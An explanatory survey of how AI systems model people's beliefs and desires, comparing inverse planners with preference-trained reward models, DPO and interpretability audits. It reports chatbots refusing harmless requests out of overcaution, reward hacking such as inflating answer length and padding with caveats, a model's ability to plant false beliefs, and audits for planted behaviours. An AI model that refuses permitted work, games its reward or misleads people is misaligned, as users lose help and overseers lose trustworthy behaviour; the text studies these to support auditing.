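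Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In one task, a man chooses between a box beside him and a basket 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and his beliefs about the contents may be wrong. In the other task, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, with action and romance in place of apples and oranges. Every situation in one task has a counterpart in the other. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers in the first task matched its answers in the second.

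| Question | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| What will he do? | 0.48 |
| What does he believe? | 0.78 |
| What does he want? | 0.18 |
| What does he believe and want? | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's action predictions in each task agreed better with a rule-based model of human reasoning than with simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. A benchmark with only one of these tasks might have counted this as a success. Muchovej and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions, as in the example of Ana, and compared the results with its direct answers about beliefs and desires. The two did not match well in either task. In a more lenient test, they fed the inferred beliefs and desires back to GPT-4o, and it often failed to predict the action it had been explaining.

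Some difference between the tasks is reasonable, since waiting an extra 85 minutes may bother someone more than walking 50 steps, but that hardly explains a correlation of 0.18 for desires. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, with data from November 2024. They expected other language models to do similarly, but that may not be true of current ones.

### What newer models can do

Many recent tests measure whether a model can use what it infers about someone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the difference between predicting another agent and adapting to it. In a game where two players do best by taking turns, GPT-4 could explain the solution but didn't follow it.

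Small models still show a gap of this kind. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B identified people's mental states in short stories 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The error is like knowing that Ana thinks the noodle bar is closed and still expecting her to go there. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, so it could use the information when the prompt drew attention to it. An explicit agent model needs no reminder because it uses the agent's belief to calculate every action.

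Larger models do much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models and people play repeated games against opponents that adapted to them. In a game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to check, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it outperformed people and adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent. The researchers inferred this adjustment by fitting explicit models of reasoning to the players' choices, much as an inverse planner would.

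Three older models earned less than people in the work game, but all three played better when prompted to predict the opponent's move first. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better play does not always mean better predictions.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a coordination game. Two copies of the same model play a tailor and a surgeon, who must pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. If each knows the other's job, "stitches" is the natural choice. If only the tailor knows both jobs, and the surgeon knows this, both should pick "scalpel". If neither knows the other's job, the researchers count "bicycle" as correct, because it is unrelated to either job.

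Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two conditions, but it struggled in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models, many of them small, succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time in the second condition. They often confused what one player knew with what both knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. No people played the game, so we don't know whether they would choose "bicycle" either.

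In the most demanding of these tests, models must create beliefs in others. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models and 40 people control of who enters which room and where objects go. For example, to make Liam falsely believe that Ava is in the break room, a player can let him see her there, send him out and then move her. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the people. Its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, even though the underlying tasks were the same.

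For each task, the models also answered questions about a story in which the same beliefs arose. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong on 102 of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, but it completed 74 of those 102 tasks when it had to act. An overseer who tested GPT-5 only by asking questions would have underestimated what it could do, including its ability to mislead someone.

Stronger models have since replaced nearly all of those in these tests. It is no longer safe to assume that an explicit program will understand people better than a neural network does. In the earlier comparison with LIRAS, the reasoning model o3 matched explicit inference on some judgements but fell far behind on others. None of the 2026 tests repeats Muchovej and colleagues' check that a model's predictions agree with its inferences, so they don't show whether newer models are also more consistent.

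### Whether prediction is enough for oversight

For some purposes, an overseer needs only good predictions. A robot that shares a corridor with Ana has to know where she will walk, not what food she likes. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that we judge our understanding of other people by how well it helps us predict and plan, not by whether it matches what happens in their brains. Jha and colleagues add that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, inferring a script and its internal states amounts to inferring beliefs. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether ROTE's programs resemble the way people reason about minds.

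Scripts also avoid one kind of false confidence. Different motives can produce identical behaviour, so a program that assigns a 0.976 probability to Ana preferring salad may predict every lunch correctly while being wrong about what she prefers. The Friday script predicts her behaviour without inferring her motives. An auditor can check it against next Friday's lunch, and it is wrong if she goes to the café.

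The opposing argument is that an overseer usually wants to know what will happen in new situations, and whether the outcome would be good for the person. If the noodle bar closes for a month, the Friday script still predicts that Ana will go there. A model that includes her reasons could help predict where she might go instead. Scripts also treat mistakes and choices alike. If someone sets out for the vegetarian café but always gives in at the doughnut shop, an accurate script predicts that they will buy a doughnut, and an assistant that relied on it might order one for them in advance.

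Readable code doesn't guarantee an informative explanation. Jha and colleagues illustrate ROTE with a robot that has to put a toy fire truck on a chest. The inferred program checks whether the robot has the truck, then steps through exploring, navigating and placing. It predicts the type of action but doesn't include the chest, so an overseer couldn't tell from the code where the truck would end up. Another program printed in the paper, from the grid world, mostly picks a free square at random.

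Which answer is better depends on what the overseer has to decide. Accurate predictions are enough to keep out of Ana's way, but acting on her behalf requires some account of what she wants, even an uncertain one. Jha and colleagues propose that future systems could learn to choose how much structure to assume in each situation, from fixed routines to full reasoning about goals. Such a system would have to work out whether Ana's Fridays are a habit or serve some purpose, even though the two look the same as long as nothing changes.

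## How preference-trained reward models compare

Chatbot developers also need to model what people want, but they seldom write that model as a program. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to score answers accordingly. They then use the scores to train the chatbot. Developers don't give the reward model a list of goals or a planner, but they train it with a formula that also appears in the program for Ana's lunch.

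### From comparisons to a chatbot

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot where to have lunch. Answer A recommends the café, answer B recommends the noodle bar, and she prefers A. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, summarise the standard way to learn from such choices. It assumes that every answer has a reward r and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

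P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If r(A) is 1 and r(B) is 0, Ana picks A with probability 0.731. A salad-lover walks to the café with the same probability, because the Bradley–Terry formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1. Developers use it as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers to many different prompts.
2. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, the reward. They then adjust the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.
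3. They train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour.

In the second step, a comparison has the most effect when the network gave a low probability to the person's choice. Training pushes the two rewards apart with a force equal to 1 minus that probability. If Ana chooses A over B when their rewards are equal, the force is 0.5. If A's reward is already higher by 4, the force is only 0.018.

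The third step maximises

average reward − λ × divergence from the original chatbot

The divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best possible chatbot by this measure gives each answer with probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

Suppose the chatbot recommends the café 20% of the time before training, and the reward is 1 for recommending the café and 0 for the noodle bar. Training raises the café's share to 65% with λ = 0.5 and to almost 100% with λ = 0.1.

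Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives

reward = λ × log(new probability ÷ original probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels out between two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. In the example, the café answer went from 0.20 to 0.65 and the noodle bar answer from 0.80 to 0.35, which implies a reward difference of 1. The reward is only implicit in how training changed the chatbot's probabilities.

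### What the formula leaves out

Inverse planners and preference-trained reward models both infer what people want from their choices, under an assumed rule for how people choose. An inverse planner applies the rule to values it computes from a person's beliefs, costs and plans, while a reward model applies it directly to the text of an answer.

Suppose the noodle bar has reopened after its repairs, but Ana hasn't heard. She compares two answers, one correctly saying that it is open and the other saying that it is still closed. She prefers the second because it matches her belief. An inverse planner with a variable for her beliefs could attribute this choice to her mistaken belief. The Bradley–Terry formula has no such variable, so training raises the reward of the false answer.

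The formula also leaves out planning. Ana usually judges an answer before acting on it. If she then goes to the café and finds an hour-long queue, her earlier choice still counts in favour of the answer she followed.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | Inverse planner | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | Worlds that a person or a language model has described formally | Almost any written answer to any prompt |
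| Data and labour | Someone to model the person and the world, then a few observed actions | Thousands of comparisons, but no model written by hand |
| Uncertainty | A probability for each hypothesis | Usually a single score for each answer |
| Correcting one assumption | Change a line and run the program again | Usually more data and more training |
| What an outsider can read | Goals, beliefs, costs, priors and β | Scores, and weights without labels |

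No experiment appears to have given an inverse planner and a reward model the same people's choices to learn from, so the evidence for each row comes from separate studies with different tasks.

Reward models clearly cover a wider range of tasks than probabilistic programs do. LIRAS, in which a language model writes the inverse planner, works only in grid worlds, while reward models learn from collections such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions.

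This coverage takes a lot of data. A reward model called SARM, described below, learned from about 80,000 comparisons. Sequential Inverse Plan Search recognised most human players' goals without such training, but researchers had to write the rules, the planner and the list of goals. A reward model replaces most of that expert work with many simple judgements.

If Ana prefers the café answer in 3 out of 4 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is 1.10. It is also 1.10 if she prefers it in 15 out of 20, although that is much stronger evidence. A Bayesian observer who began with no opinion about how often she picks the café answer would give a 95% range for that frequency of 0.28 to 0.95 after the 4 comparisons, and 0.53 to 0.89 after the 20. Developers can get a rough idea of a reward model's uncertainty by training several and checking where they disagree. Jacob Eisenstein and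 colleagues found in 2023 that using several models together reduces the exploitation of flaws in the reward but doesn't eliminate it.

The best evidence on correcting and inspecting assumptions comes from attempts to make reward models more like programs in these respects. An auditor can at least test an ordinary reward model, for example by lengthening an answer and seeing whether its score rises. After DPO, an auditor needs both the original and the trained chatbot even to calculate the reward.

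### Extracting principles from preferences

A comparison records what someone chose but not why. Inverse Constitutional AI aims to recover the reasons. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as "prefer the shorter answer". The method then groups similar principles and keeps a short list, called a constitution. According to *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), the first step assumes that the difference between the two answers reflects the rule behind the choice. If Ana chose the café answer because her friend works there, neither answer would contain her reason.

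A list of principles also doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose Ana's list includes brevity, giving reasons and mentioning prices. Answer A is shorter, while answer B gives reasons and prices. A majority vote picks B, but a rule that follows whichever principle has been most accurate so far might pick A.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters. They selected 30 principles for each combination of three collections of preferences and six language models. They then predicted new choices either by a majority vote of the principles or by letting a language model decide from the whole list. They also tried a refined method that discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples of where they fail. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

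| | Original method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, language model decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Correct predictions, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original method, the same list of principles led to different predictions in more than a quarter of cases, depending on who or what applied it. With the refined method, a transparent vote predicted choices nearly as well as the language model did. But either way, the principles failed to predict about a third of people's choices, so they are an incomplete account of what people wanted.

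Different language models can also apply the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. By contrast, any computer that runs Ana's program correctly will get 0.976. Plain English is easier to read than code, but an auditor who approves a list of principles has approved only part of the decision rule, because the result also depends on the model that applies them.

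Clifford and colleagues also found that quite different lists could predict choices about equally well. So a list that predicts people's choices may not contain their actual reasons, for much the same reason that behaviour alone can't identify a reward.

### PARED and its eight features

Another way to make a reward readable is to decide in advance what it can depend on. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) introduced PARED, which learns from examples of good answers instead of comparisons. It reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, one is the answer's length, and the other five describe its mix of topics.

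A simple classifier is then trained to distinguish the expert answers from the chatbot's own. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an expert wrote it. The classifier uses the features along with their squares and products, so it has 44 coefficients and a constant. The researchers trained one classifier for answers to adults and another for answers to children, for 90 parameters in total.

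Qwen2.5-3B, a small chatbot, was trained with PARED on 4,000 example answers. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original's, excluding ties. The second column is for a chatbot that had first learned to imitate the examples.

| Training method | From the original chatbot | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
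| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

After imitation, PARED did at least as well as DPO, though their confidence intervals overlap slightly. It also did much better than maximising the two scores, which suggests that learning how much each feature should count helped. But with Gemma 3 4B, another small chatbot, maximising the scores after imitation won 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 61.8%.

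The coefficients were most useful when training went wrong. In one experiment, the researchers fitted the classifier once and then left it unchanged. The coefficients on length were positive, so the classifier tended to rate longer answers as more expert. During training, the chatbot's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert answers averaged 532. Ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features, the published coefficients imply that this growth raised the classifier's odds that an answer to an adult was expert about tenfold. By the end, the classifier usually rated the chatbot's answers as more expert than the experts' answers.

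Anyone who read the coefficients beforehand could have predicted this risk. Refitting the classifier throughout training kept answers to about 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Removing length from the features while keeping the classifier fixed worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7%. An ordinary reward model has no single coefficient for length, so an auditor would have to discover the problem by testing or by watching the answers grow.

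PARED's reward is only partly readable, though. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from Gemma 3 27B, a much larger language model, so an auditor can see how much helpfulness counts but not how Gemma scored it. Honesty isn't among the eight features, just as Ana's friend isn't among the hypotheses in her program. The expert answers came from GPT-5.1 rather than people, so the experiment shows that PARED can learn what distinguishes one chatbot's answers from another's, but not how well it would recover human values.

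### Finding features inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns features, so researchers don't have to choose them in advance. It describes another network's internal activity using a large set of these features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will have one recognisable meaning.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model, SARM. The network reads a prompt and an answer as far as its middle layer, where the autoencoder turns its activity into features. The reward is then a weighted sum:

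reward = Σ activation of feature i × weight of feature i

The version based on Llama 3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. To find out what a feature means, the researchers collected passages that activate it and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, for example, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

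An auditor who thinks the reward model overvalues technical language can lower the weight of that feature without changing the scores of answers that don't activate it. The researchers report that changing the weights of some safety features shifted the rewards for the intended answers and hardly affected others. They also report better results than conventional reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard test, so the extra transparency did not seem to reduce quality.

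SARM comes closest to Ana's program in letting people correct one assumption at a time. But its features describe answers, while the variables in Ana's program describe her beliefs and costs, so changing the weight of a feature for technical language can't correct a mistake about what a rater believed. The feature descriptions also depend on how GPT-4o interprets examples, and some features are active too rarely for anyone to describe them.

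Similar methods help with narrower questions. *SAFER* (2025) searches for safety-related features in a trained reward model. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) performs preference training by adjusting sparse features in a chatbot. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a small preference model from a few prominent features. For questions about truthfulness, four of the model's ten most important features concerned whether statements were correct. This is partly reassuring, but an auditor would still have to explain the other six.

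### Reconstructing a chatbot's reward with IR³

An outsider may have access to a chatbot but not to the reward model behind it. In February 2026, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, described a way to infer that reward from the chatbot's behaviour, so that the chatbot takes the place of Ana in the inference. Their main concern is reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward without giving better answers. The method works as follows:

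1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the chatbot before and after preference training.
2. Show a new reward network one answer from after training and four from before, and train it to pick out the odd one. The probability of each choice again follows the Boltzmann rule.
3. Use a sparse autoencoder to divide the resulting reward into contributions from separate features.
4. Compare these contributions with those in 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking. Flag any feature that adds to the reward in these examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual.

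For instance, suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats normally contributes 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 in the known examples. That is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags the feature.

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained chatbots with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in its results 0.89 is the maximum.) The original and reconstructed rewards ranked the same answer higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. New chatbots trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean they were equally good. DPO copied the original behaviour slightly better, but it doesn't produce a separate reward that an auditor can examine.

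In a chatbot that had learned to give overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. Eight related to wordy elaboration, six to repetition, five to unnecessary caveats and three to padding with lists. In another chatbot, which was too cautious, retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. It still refused 91.2% of harmful requests, compared with 89.8% before.

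These results are useful to an auditor who already knows what kind of hacking to look for. The method needs examples of it, so it could miss a kind that nobody has noticed. The researchers acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and they aim for one that explains the chatbot's behaviour well enough to find and fix problems. Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only what the chatbot's training rewarded, so it would reproduce any mismatch between the original reward model and what people wanted.

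### Rewards that people can maintain

Repairing a chatbot in this way still requires another round of training. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes keeping the reward separate from any one chatbot or robot, so that people can correct it once and reuse it in later systems. Malomgré and Simoens argue that current methods, especially DPO, waste work because they make what developers have learned about safety inseparable from one model's weights.

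In one proposal, a reward model learns directly from examples of expert behaviour. A team of AI agents then searches for situations where it gives unreasonable scores. The system groups similar faults so a human expert doesn't have to review each one, and the expert marks what is wrong or suggests a correction. Before the expert approves a correction, the agents attack the corrected version and check that it still handles known good cases properly.

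How easily people could make such corrections depends on the kind of reward model. Suppose a model scores Ana's lunches by comparing them with the most similar lunches on record. If one record is wrong, deleting it changes only the scores of similar lunches. Models of this kind struggle with complicated inputs such as long texts. Deep networks handle these much better, but correcting them on one kind of input can damage what they have learned about others. Malomgré and Simoens suggest combining the two kinds of model, or building a reward from a library of smaller parts.

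This is a research plan, and its only example is a toy world in which the process finds and corrects one faulty region of the reward. There is no evidence yet that people could maintain a modern chatbot's reward this way. Ana's program already allows this kind of local correction, but only because it covers so little.

### Reading individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers thought that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, mixed unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, roughly 90% have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis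 and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Other work supports part of this claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research from Anthropic's fellowship programme on what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, has the same effect on the output for two subjects with little in common, promoting the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

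In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their activity. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so an auditor might be able to ignore most neurons at any given moment.

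However, the number of neurons needed grows with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed each of 23 open models the same 2.9% increase in error. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

Some researchers doubt that the findings change much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to break networks down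 completely to more immediate safety problems, such as monitoring and explaining unwanted behaviour.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, so many of its neurons may be as readable as those of other language models. If so, audits could become simpler, because an auditor could examine the reward model directly without first training an autoencoder that only approximates its activity. Comparing neurons before and after preference training might also show what the training changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that this kind of comparison helped an auditor discover behaviours deliberately planted in language models. In their tests, however, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These studies looked only at language models, so the benefit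 for auditing the preferences learned by reward models is untested.

Outsiders would still need access to the network. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether interpretability techniques work on those labs' unpublished architectures.

Reading a reward model's neurons also wouldn't recover information missing from its training data. Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that raises the reward of answers with caveats. The people who compared the answers may have wanted the caveats or taken them as a sign of expertise. The Bradley–Terry formula treats these motives alike, so even a perfect description of the neuron wouldn't show which one led to their choices.
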